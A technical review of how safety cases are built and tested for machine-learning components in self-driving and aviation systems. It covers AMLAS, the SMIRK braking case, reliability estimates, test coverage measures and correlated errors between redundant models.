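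Now suppose that the second detector misses a tenth of the people whom the first one misses. The joint miss rate is then 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Although the second detector still catches 90% of the first one's misses, this rate is 100 times what the engineers calculated and no longer meets the target of fewer than 1 in 10,000.

By the same formula as before, engineers need 29 misses by the first detector, all caught by the second, to show with 95% confidence that the shared portion is below a tenth. A detector that misses 1 in 1,000 people takes about 29,000 encounters to produce 29 misses. Testing the pair directly would take about 30,000, so this approach saves almost no testing. The team could collect misses faster by seeking out difficult scenes, but the detectors may share more or fewer of their misses there than in ordinary traffic.

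A second detector also does not compensate for unrepresentative tests. If both detectors' tests leave out the same 1% of encounters, the worst-case bound for the pair is still about 1 in 100, even if the detectors fail independently in all other encounters.

AMLAS makes this gap easy to overlook. Hawkins and colleagues allow engineers to give a learned component a less strict requirement when components that do not use machine learning provide redundancy. A team that extends this to two learned detectors might allow each a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Engineers make this decision in stage 1, and it relies on the detectors failing independently, but each detector's safety case assumes that its requirement is right. Both safety cases could therefore be complete even though nobody has argued that the detectors fail on different people.

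The same problem arises with a single detector that looks at several frames. In another example from Hawkins and colleagues, a model must be 80% accurate, and the car decides whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over a series of frames. If the mistakes in 11 frames were independent, the majority would be wrong only about 1.2% of the time. But whatever hides a person in one frame may hide them in all 11, and then voting does not help.

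### Confidence arguments

A value of *c* below 1 is a weakness in the reasoning from test results to behaviour on real streets, even if the tests are perfect. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a 2011 method for dealing with such weaknesses. Engineers write the safety argument as usual and link it to a separate confidence argument at assurance claim points, which Picardi and colleagues also use.

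A confidence argument can concern the context, the evidence or the inference. For the pedestrian detector, the context might be a description of town streets, which must match the streets where people will drive the car. The evidence is the count of misses, which must be correct. The inference is the step from 30,000 tests to all future encounters. In each case, the engineers give their grounds for confidence, list the remaining doubts (called assurance deficits) and argue that these are too small to matter. Here, 1 − c measures the deficit in the inference and must be below 1 in 10,000.

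Burton and Herd also distinguish four levels of uncertainty, following the economist Sheila Dow. Level 1 is chance in the world itself. Level 2 is uncertainty about a probability, which a confidence interval can express. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete enough for the probability to mean much. At level 4, people cannot assume they know how the system and its surroundings work, and they can no longer produce reliable numbers. Extra tests of the same kind narrow the confidence interval at level 2. The value of *c* is a level 3 problem, and a kind of encounter nobody has imagined belongs at level 4.

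Researchers disagree about how far to quantify these doubts. Kläs and colleagues accept expert estimates of how often a car will leave its intended scope if the estimates are pessimistic enough. In their stop-sign example, they take a figure of 0.0005 from records of where vehicles have driven and how often signs change. Burton and Herd are more cautious, pointing out that methods for calculating confidence in a whole argument need reliable values for its parts, but people often choose those values subjectively.

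This caution seems justified for the pedestrian detector. Raising an expert's estimate of *c* from 0.99 to 0.999 improves the bound about ninefold, and probably no one could tell the two values apart by judgement. The formula is still useful because it shows how accurate the estimate would have to be.

The engineers could also narrow the claim. *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML* argues that the ability to argue for safety depends on the complexity of the task, environment, data and model. A shuttle that follows one fenced route is less useful than a car in town, but it meets far fewer kinds of encounter. Its makers might be able to film nearly all of them, which would make the safety case stronger.

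### Extensions and a proposal from 2026

AMLAS mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without colliding. Such a system generates much of its own experience, so engineers cannot simply check a finished data set. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) deals with vision-language-action models. Paterson and colleagues say large language models are not AMLAS's main concern, and they plan to extend the method to keep a safety case valid throughout a system's life.

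Lee and colleagues designed their 2026 method for generative AI and other systems whose abilities developers discover only after training. They reviewed 112 studies and found three recurring weaknesses:

- Safety cases often claim that a system is no worse than another one without showing that the other was safe or setting a numerical limit.
- They often fail to say how independent, recent or reproducible the evidence is.
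- At most 10% of the studies link claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment.

AMLAS organises a safety case by development stage, whereas Lee and colleagues organise theirs by the kind of claim, argument and evidence, and match each kind of argument to a form of reasoning. The requirement for the pedestrian detector would need a threshold-based argument, which uses statistics to show that a risk is below a limit. Lee and colleagues warn that statistical reasoning is sensitive to biased data and to assumptions of independence, the two weaknesses in the calculations above. Their templates require engineers to state the threshold, the criteria for good evidence, and the changes, such as retraining the detector, that would mean rechecking the case.

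The two-detector design would use what Lee and colleagues call a barrier argument, which relies on several independent safeguards. They correctly classify it as deductive, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true, but independence is one of those premises and the hardest to establish. An engineer who fills in this template will have a valid argument but may still have no evidence that the second detector will notice people the first one misses.

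### Whether a full checklist is enough

Several researchers object to treating survey categories, or the stages of AMLAS, as a checklist in which having something under every heading amounts to a safety case. Kläs and colleagues criticise an earlier argument for automotive AI because it lists good practices without showing why they are sufficient for safety. They also note that under AMLAS, engineers document and justify shortcomings in their data, but the method provides no way to include the effect of those shortcomings in the estimated failure rate.

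In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) argued that safety engineers had described processes and argument structures without detailed criteria for the evidence, and that machine learning researchers had improved individual measures without making clear whether these could together achieve acceptable safety. A year later, Burton and Herd still found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient.

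The case for checklists is that people forget things. Without the grid of 16,856 combinations, nobody may notice that the sign in the rain is missing, and without a separate claim about the test data, a team might never ask what its 30,000 encounters represent. Lee and colleagues add that AI systems change quickly and that teams without formal experience of safety cases often have to assess them, so templates can make the work more consistent. But these teams may also be the least able to recognise when evidence does not support a claim. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

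The calculations support the critics on whether to accept a safety case. A team could produce every document that AMLAS requires, pass 30,000 tests and still be unable to guarantee fewer than 1 miss in 100, because *c* is 0.99. The defenders are right about rejection, because a reviewer can send a case back without reading the rest if the team has no evidence that its test data suit the operating context.

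Better checklists would help, but each item needs a standard that evidence can fail to meet. A team can easily tick "the data are representative", but it would find "the tests leave out fewer than 1 in 10,000 real encounters" much harder to support, and if it could not, it would know what was missing. AMLAS does not yet provide such standards for the properties it took from the survey. Paterson and colleagues leave open, among other questions, how to define precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective.

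## What published safety cases show

A team must support every claim in a safety case with a number or a reason before the case is finished, so finished cases are a good test of the gaps the surveys reported. Few finished cases are public. The most complete covers the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system built by Borg and colleagues. Other researchers have developed parts of a safety case in more depth than the SMIRK case does, and readers can check some of their assumptions against SMIRK's published results.

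### SMIRK, a whole case for a small world

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. A radar tracks objects ahead, and if the car would hit one in less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, compares that part of the image with the training data, and a set of rules rejects implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

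Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it could brake for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone, which the driver can do nothing about. The anomaly detector exists to prevent ghost braking.

The operational domain is a single-lane country road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead, with speeds of up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. The team scripted 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, and 20 for each of five simple shapes such as cones and cubes. It trained the pedestrian network on three of the figures, used two for internal tests, and kept a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for the final verification. Engineers who had not helped develop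 the network led that verification.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

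SMIRK also had to place pedestrians to within 50 cm, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement, but the last row of the table uses a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK meets only the looser limit, and without it the network produces too many false positives, so neither configuration meets all the requirements as written. Readers can find this mistake only because the team published both the requirements and the results.

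The anomaly detector also raises the number of missed pedestrian images within 50 m from 165 to 2,927. Images of the construction worker, who can be expected to stand in the road, account for 92% of the extra misses. Missed images of him rise from 54 to 2,600, while those of the businesswoman rise from 74 to 87. His work clothes may look unlike anything in the training data. SMIRK also follows the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so a single wrong rejection could stop it from braking for him at all. Tambon and colleagues had warned that researchers study robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs separately. In SMIRK, the anomaly detector works against the pedestrian detector by rejecting correct detections.

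To test the whole system, the team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios. SMIRK started braking in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person 20 m ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hardly slowed down. Both collisions count as passes because the test requires only that SMIRK brake. The team then repeated the scenarios with small random changes, and SMIRK passed again. Even if all 50 runs were a random sample of real encounters, they would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK brakes in at least about 94% of such encounters.

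The reasons for the limits are also unclear. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in AMLAS and drew on earlier research for the limits on misses and false positives. They checked that SMIRK could reach the accuracy threshold, but they did not derive the limits from an acceptable number of collisions. The case therefore lacks an argument that a detector with a 7% miss rate would be safe enough.

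Using a simulator removes other gaps. It supplies the labels, so nobody has to check human labelling. Representativeness is easy to argue because the operational domain contains only what is in the catalogue. Borg and colleagues also report limitations. Objects appear in a scene only if somebody scripts them, so the network sees very few that are not pedestrians, and all the pedestrians share one radar signature. The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that the team switches it off within 10 m. For a real car, they expect the parts of the case about data and deployment to change the most.

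### Estimating a failure rate from small regions

A test score for SMIRK gives every image the same weight, however rare the scene would be in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a model will misclassify the next input it receives. They combine the operational profile, which describes how often each input occurs in use, with local robustness, which describes how often the model errs on slight variations of an input. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

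λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two cells. Daylight accounts for 99% of a detector's inputs and has a failure rate of 0.1%, and dusk accounts for the other 1% and has a failure rate of 5%. The overall rate is 0.149%, and a third of it comes from dusk.

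Each cell must be small enough that every input in it has the same right answer. Inputs with different right answers are usually at least some minimum distance apart, so the team measures that distance in the data and makes the cells smaller than that. In a toy problem with points on a square, this produced 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across the cells was 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49% because many points lay near the boundary between the two classes, where the model made most of its mistakes.

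Images have far too many cells for this, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a few numbers, use those to estimate how common such images are, and test variations of a random selection of images. They tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with one model trained in the ordinary way and another trained adversarially, using images altered to fool the model.

| Model | Error on the test set | Estimated failure rate |
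|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. An engineer choosing between them needs to know whether real images vary in the way the estimate assumes. Dong and colleagues assume that every variation within a cell is equally likely, which for photographs amounts to random noise in the pixels. Rain and low sun change an image in a much more orderly way. Dong and colleagues accept that a safety case would have to justify this assumption, and for most cameras that would be difficult.

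The method makes six other assumptions. One is that the data set reflects actual use, although developers often deliberately balance their training data to give rare classes enough examples. Another is that the model's own majority answer is correct in cells that contain no data. If a detector consistently failed to recognise people in wheelchairs, a cell that covered them but contained no data would count as a success. Dong and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest paying people to label such regions. The version for images tests only around collected images, so the estimate leaves out any kind of scene that nobody photographed. Like an ordinary test, the estimate therefore needs an argument that its data are representative, and that argument is missing.

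Dong and colleagues applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and other equipment. Their hazard analysis traced how a misclassified object could affect the path-planning software and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. Many machine learning studies leave out this link between an error and harm, but the team could not set a safety target for the vehicle. They proposed requiring it to do as well as human divers or remote operators, but noted that statistics on divers and operators may not exist. Without a target, even a perfect estimate of the failure rate can't show that the vehicle is safe enough.

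Dong and colleagues also tested a physical ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training had improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability, but for the ground vehicle it reduced mean average precision on the test set from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. They concluded that adversarial training can harm reliability if a model loses too much accuracy on ordinary images. A safety case that cites adversarial training as evidence of robustness would therefore need to report how the training affected performance on each class.

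Dong and colleagues' safety argument covers only classification. It does not develop the claims that the model places objects correctly, detects them in time and tracks them from one moment to the next. These claims matter at least as much for a pedestrian detector, because a network can correctly label a person who is in the road but place them on the pavement. Dong and colleagues expect the same approach to work for all three claims, with a separate reliability measure for each, but they have not built those measures.

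### From a safety objective to a miss rate

Neither SMIRK nor the underwater vehicle has a performance target derived from an acceptable level of harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to derive one, using the example of an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign.

Aviation software does not normally have failure-rate targets. Kläs and colleagues explain that software always gives the same output for the same input and state, so safety standards set failure rates for hardware and require careful development for software. A trained network is also deterministic, but nobody can predict which images it will receive, so engineers can still give a probability that it will get the next one wrong.

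Pilots also look out for the signs, so a failed warning counts as minor, and the guidance allows one such failure in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree that Pai adapts from earlier work allots 4 failures in 10,000 flights to missed signs. Halving that rate to account for an average of two signs and four hours per flight gives a target of 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

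P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives about 1 in 20,000.

The test set has to be large enough to tell 0.1 from 0.124. Pai uses a standard statistical bound,

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

with ε = 0.012, half the difference between the two rates, and δ = 0.001, the accepted chance that the measured rate is off by more than ε. This requires 26,393 independent images from a representative sample.

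The derivation links a component's score to harm caused by the whole system, a step that Salay and colleagues found missing in an earlier template. The resulting requirement is surprisingly lenient, allowing the network to miss one image in ten. Pai also corrected the older fault tree, which had treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning system, even though a warning can be missing while every part of the system is running.

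Like a majority vote over video frames, the calculation depends on the misses being independent. If low sun hid the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, the system would fail at least 50 times as often as the target allows. Pai states this assumption, and a team using the method would need evidence that the misses are independent.

SMIRK's results allow a rough check of whether misses are independent in another detector. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed 2.0% of the pedestrian images within 80 m. If those misses were independent, about 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 2.3%, about six times as high. For the network alone, the figure was about 70 times what would be expected if misses were independent. The pedestrians were simulated, and airport signs may differ, but the misses clustered in ideal weather with no glare or dirt on the lens.

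The derivation also covers only missed signs. Pai assumes that the camera works and that nothing else in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. The paper sets requirements but doesn't test whether a network meets them.

### A car that takes instructions

In all these examples, engineers can say what the right output is for a given image. This is harder for SimLingo, the vision-language-action model discussed in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*. SimLingo receives camera images and plain-language instructions, and produces driving actions and a written commentary. An instruction to reverse is harmless on an empty road but may be fatal if someone is standing behind the car.

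The paper offers one argument pattern for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Its hazard analysis identifies what a dangerous instruction could lead to in each of nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what could go wrong, so the method adds "safe events", which describe what should happen after a safe instruction.

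Both claims are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. The safe events have no risk ratings, even though a car that ignored a passenger's order to stop for a child would be dangerous. The paper's reason for accepting safe instructions is that the car should reach its destination without collecting too many of the simulator's penalty points.

Several categories from the older surveys fit SimLingo poorly. Ashmore and colleagues required accurate labels, but "overtake" can't be labeled correctly without a description of the traffic. Their idea of completeness would have to include everything a passenger might say. Salay and colleagues assumed that engineers would keep machine learning inside single components, and AMLAS starts from safety requirements for one component. SimLingo uses a single model to turn images and words into driving actions, so there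 may be no separate pedestrian detector whose misses engineers can count. The surveys also treat explanations as something engineers must extract from a network, but SimLingo generates its own explanations, and engineers must find out whether they are true.

Other categories still apply, since SimLingo's test routes must represent real roads and engineers need trials outside the simulator. The published case is partial, and the patterns do not yet cover the inputs that are probably hardest to handle safely, namely ambiguous or malicious instructions and inconsistencies between the model's visual and text inputs.

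### Where the cases and the surveys agree

The table compares how each work deals with four claims that a safety case for a learned component usually needs.

| Claim | SMIRK | Dong and colleagues | Pai | SimLingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The performance target is strict enough | Limits adapted from earlier work | No numerical target for the underwater vehicle | Derived from a safety objective | Ratings of severity, likelihood and controllability |
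| The data match the operational domain | The simulator's catalogue defines the domain | Assumed | Required of future test data | Simulator only |
| The labels are right | The simulator supplies them | The model's own answers fill some gaps | Outside the derivation | Depends on the traffic situation |
| Trials are realistic | Simulator only | Simulator and a physical ground vehicle | No trials | Simulator only |

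The surveys were right about both data and formal verification. None of the four works shows that its data represent a real operational domain. The teams instead assume that the data are representative or narrow the domain to fit them. Borg and colleagues relied on tests because they considered proof methods less mature for a network as complex as theirs, which has about 7.5 million parameters.

The cases also reveal problems that the surveys described less clearly. SMIRK has plenty of the checkable requirements that the surveys recommended, but a requirement can be easy to check and still have an arbitrary limit. The surveys discussed the risk that two redundant models make the same mistakes. In SMIRK's results, a single model repeats its mistakes from image to image, which undermines any argument that relies on several images of the same person. The problem with the construction worker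 appears only when the detector and its monitor run together, so separate studies of the two would have missed it.

Wrong labels rarely come up as a problem in these cases, but this is weak evidence that they matter little, because SMIRK had no human labellers and a company filming real streets would have them.

### Who writes the cases, and who publishes them

Four works are too few to show how common any gap is. Their writers also had reasons to want the methods to succeed. Dong and colleagues, Pai, and the SimLingo team each demonstrated their own method. Borg and colleagues were more independent because they did not invent AMLAS, although they invited its developers to give a workshop. Their outside reviewers were journal referees, who do not have to decide whether a car may use public roads. The writers' interest in success makes the gaps they admitted more believable, because they had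 little reason to exaggerate them.

The SMIRK project helps explain why most commercial safety cases are unpublished. The companies involved were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even though SMIRK exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues report that legal discussions can completely stall such projects. To go ahead, they removed most of the record of which partner had contributed what and added a warning against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They accept that this compromise weakens their study, since readers can't tell who was responsible for which decision.

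The safety cases that outsiders can read come mostly from research systems, and a carmaker's case could look quite different. Dong and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars have millions of miles of road-test data, which should make it easier to estimate how often each kind of scene occurs. These companies also have to label real images and handle real weather, which SMIRK's team avoided. Their cases may therefore have stronger evidence than SMIRK's that the data are representative and weaker evidence that the labels are correct, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the cases.

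## Evidence from testing and operation

Outsiders can't inspect a carmaker's unpublished safety case, but they can check many of the methods it probably relies on, because researchers have published tests of those methods. A survey's table lists the property each method is supposed to support, and experiments, several from 2026, show how well it does so.

### Whether the data match the street

Engineers can compare a data set with the operational domain by counting situations or by measuring a distance.

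Counting gives scenario coverage. Suppose a team varies the light (day or dusk), the weather (dry or rain) and the person (adult, child or wheelchair user), which makes 12 combinations. With dozens of factors nobody could test every combination, so testers often aim to cover every pair of values, such as "dusk and child". Here there are 16 pairs, and six images cover them all:

| Person | One image | Another image |
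|---|---|---|
| Adult | Day, dry | Dusk, rain |
| Child | Day, rain | Dusk, dry |
| Wheelchair user | Day, dry | Dusk, rain |

The score is 100%, although no image shows a wheelchair user at dusk in dry weather. The score also ignores any factor that the team left off its list. Input distribution coverage (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) doesn't need a handwritten list. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a network compresses the images into a few learned features, and the method counts combinations of those features. They describe its correlation with fault detection as strong. But the network learns its features from collected images, so a kind of scene missing from the collection may not show up as a gap.

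A distance compares how often things occur in two data sets. One common choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P · log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q · log₂(Q / M), with M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the shares of each category in the two sets. The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the sets have no category in common. If 10% of the test images show dusk but 30% of real encounters happen at dusk, the divergence is about 0.05. It is also 0 if the team measured only the lighting and the sets differ only in how people dress.

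An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that the measured distance between two datasets can be small even when the datasets differ greatly. They compared the 10,000 test photographs of CIFAR-10 with sets made by adding random noise to copies of only 100 photographs. They recorded how strongly the images in each set activated a network's neurons and calculated the divergence between the records, averaged over 20 retrained networks. The divergence was 0.00008 when the 100 photographs came from 100 different clusters of similar images, and 0.011, about 140 times as high, when they all came from one cluster.

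The measure therefore detected a lack of variety, but it barely distinguished 10,000 photographs from noisy copies of 100. Another measure counts how many clusters a test set reaches, and by that measure 40 photographs were enough to represent all 10,000. The result fairly supports Kim and colleagues' point about diversity, but a safety case needs evidence that limits the miss rate. Even if those 40 images were a random sample of real encounters, passing all of them would limit the miss rate only to about 7%.

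These experiments compare data sets with one another, not with failures in use. A project on a self-driving golf cart, described in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), came somewhat closer. The paper cites an estimate that developers would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety by driving alone. Simulation is the usual alternative, so the team tested the cart on a simulated road and in a laboratory, where it ran on rollers in front of a panel with a car printed on it.

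Three problems appeared in the laboratory that had never appeared in the simulator:

- The object detector rarely recognised the car. It often classified the whole panel as a bed, probably because of the blank white space around the picture.
- After a single instruction to brake, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.
- The laser sensor that was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot either missed an obstacle there or measured its distance poorly.

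The first problem is weak evidence about real traffic because it involved a printed panel rather than a car. The other two are more worrying because they came from how the real equipment behaved. A team could have covered every scenario in the simulator without finding either. The simulator also processed only about 57 seconds of driving per minute, with delays that varied from run to run, so Bloomfield and colleagues could not repeat a test exactly. This makes even a simple comparison of old and new software versions less reliable.

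A safety case needs to show what share of real encounters its tests represent, and there is still no accepted way to measure this. Coverage scores and distances between data sets are tested methods, but they measure only how varied a data set is or how similar it is to another in certain features. The gap that Ashmore and colleagues called completeness over the operational domain therefore remains open.

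### Neuron coverage and its successors

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test pushes above a chosen threshold. Take a network with four neurons and a threshold of 0.25:

| Test image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult in daylight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Adult at dusk | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Child half hidden by a van | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

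The image of the adult in daylight activates neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50% of the four neurons. The image of the adult at dusk adds neuron 2, which raises coverage to 75%. The image of the child activates neurons 1, 2 and 3 together for the first time, but coverage stays at 75% because the measure ignores combinations. An engineer who selects tests by coverage would therefore drop that image, even if the network misses the child.

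The coverage score depends heavily on the threshold. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines a neuron as covered if its output is above zero, and by that rule the adult in daylight alone would score 75%. Differences in threshold may help explain why published results differ so much. Pei and colleagues found that all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons, depending on the network. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered almost all the neurons, and adds that unusual inputs could still produce new behaviour after coverage had reached 100%.

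Researchers can test directly whether higher coverage finds more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes an experiment with 30 set-ups, which combined six pairings of a network and an image collection with five sizes of test set, from 100 to 1,000 images. For each set-up, the researchers calculated how closely a test set's score on a measure followed the number of faults it revealed. They counted a group of similar mistakes as one fault, because a developer learns little more from ten mistakes with the same cause than from one.

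They also tried two measures that ignore the network under test and look only at the images. Geometric diversity describes each image by a list of features, treats the list as an arrow, and calculates the squared volume that the arrows span:

G = det(V · Vᵀ)

Each row of V holds one image's features. For two arrows of length 1, G is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.36 if they are about 37 degrees apart, and 0 if they are the same.

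| Measure | What raises the score | Set-ups with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | More neurons above the threshold | 2 |
| k-multisection coverage | More sections of each neuron's normal range | 5 |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs outside the normal range | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above the normal range | 2 |
| Top-k coverage | More neurons that are among the most active in their layer | 4 |
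| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | A wider spread in how improbable the activations are, given the training data | 3 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | A wider spread in how far the activations are from those in training | 0 |
| Standard deviation | More varied image features | 10 |
| Geometric diversity | Image features that span a larger volume | 30 |

The seven coverage measures together produced 18 positive results in 210 attempts, and chance would account for some of those. Geometric diversity produced positive results in all 30 attempts. Both the diversity score and the grouping of mistakes depend on image features, which could itself create a correlation, but the researchers checked for this effect and found none. A more serious limitation is that the images were digits, items of clothing and small photographs, so the result still needs a test on street scenes.

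Coverage does slightly better as a guide for generating new tests. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison of coverage-driven methods with gradient-based methods, which alter an image in the direction that most increases the network's error. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective, but also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven methods had uncovered. The two approaches apparently find different defects, which is a reason to keep using coverage-driven methods as well.

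Supporters of coverage have responded with better measures, such as neural coverage, which Yuan and colleagues presented in 2023. They argued that a threshold discards information and that neurons in a layer work together. Their measure therefore uses no threshold and adds up how much the neurons' outputs vary and how much they vary together. In their experiments, it outperformed the older measures.

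Kim and colleagues replied that Yuan and colleagues' measure isn't a coverage measure, because adding a test can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes the original tests. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same ImageNet test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.4% below the highest. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't tell from the score when to stop testing. In every network they examined, more than 89% of the score came from the last layer.

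Kim and colleagues also questioned Yuan and colleagues' assumption that CIFAR-10's 10,000 ordinary test images should score higher than 1,000 images with small adversarial changes that left the network's answers the same. To check it, they made 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network and counted how many each test set exposed. The ordinary images exposed 44 and the altered ones 46. This difference is too small to show that the altered images are better, but it does show that the assumption was unsafe. Kim and colleagues would prefer to compare measures on faults that developers have actually made, but say that no comprehensive collection of such faults exists yet.

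Neuron coverage still doesn't measure how well tests expose mistakes, and neither does its most sophisticated successor. Geometric diversity does track the number of faults on small images, so the wider gap has narrowed. But a diversity score has no natural 100% either, so Ashmore and colleagues' question of how much testing is enough remains unanswered.

### Mistakes that two networks share

Researchers often measure shared mistakes with error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to whether two systems are right or wrong on the same images. Suppose two networks are each wrong on 10% of images. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. If both are wrong on 7% instead, they are either both right or both wrong on 94% of images, compared with 82% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.67.

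Values of that size are common for image classifiers. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) compared networks with human observers and found in all three experiments that two networks shared more of their mistakes than two people did. It concluded that combining such networks may help less than engineers would like.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time. Two networks with different designs but the same training images had a consistency of 0.56 to 0.74 across five test sets, compared with 0.09 to 0.67 for two networks with the same design, one of them trained on images with altered textures. Salay and colleagues had recommended varying both the models and the training sets of redundant pedestrian detectors. This result suggests that the training sets matter more, probably because networks learn the same shortcuts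 from the same images, like the detector that recognises zebra crossings instead of people.

In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), the mistakes of classifiers built from image generators resembled people's mistakes more closely than ordinary networks' mistakes did. Pairing one with an ordinary detector might therefore also reduce shared misses, but the experiments involved naming objects, not finding pedestrians in traffic.

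Recent work on language models adds a useful formula. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which two models are wrong together as

joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent models would produce, and the second is the extra cost of correlation.

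Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models from five families to judge claims in five data sets, and counted how often a pair accepted the same false claim. One version of the experiment used each model's internal activations instead of its written answers. In that version, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, joint errors rose slightly. The researchers concluded that a checker's accuracy matters more than whether it comes from another family.

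That conclusion may not carry over to pedestrian detectors, because their error rates have to be much lower. Models that are often wrong share many mistakes by chance, and correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors in this experiment. If two detectors each missed 1 in 1,000 people, correlation would account for nearly all their joint misses. The same drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would then prevent about 28% of joint misses, but both detectors would still miss the same person about 260 times as often as if their errors were independent. The correlation between real detectors may not be 0.26, but even a seemingly modest correlation can be far from independence.

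Voting does not remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in two larger collections of results, where more accurate models tended to agree more often on wrong answers. If the same is true of detectors, improving both of a team's networks may make them less independent. Some designs still rely on independence, such as the majority vote among differently trained models proposed in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025), which cites research on ensembles whose members make independent errors.

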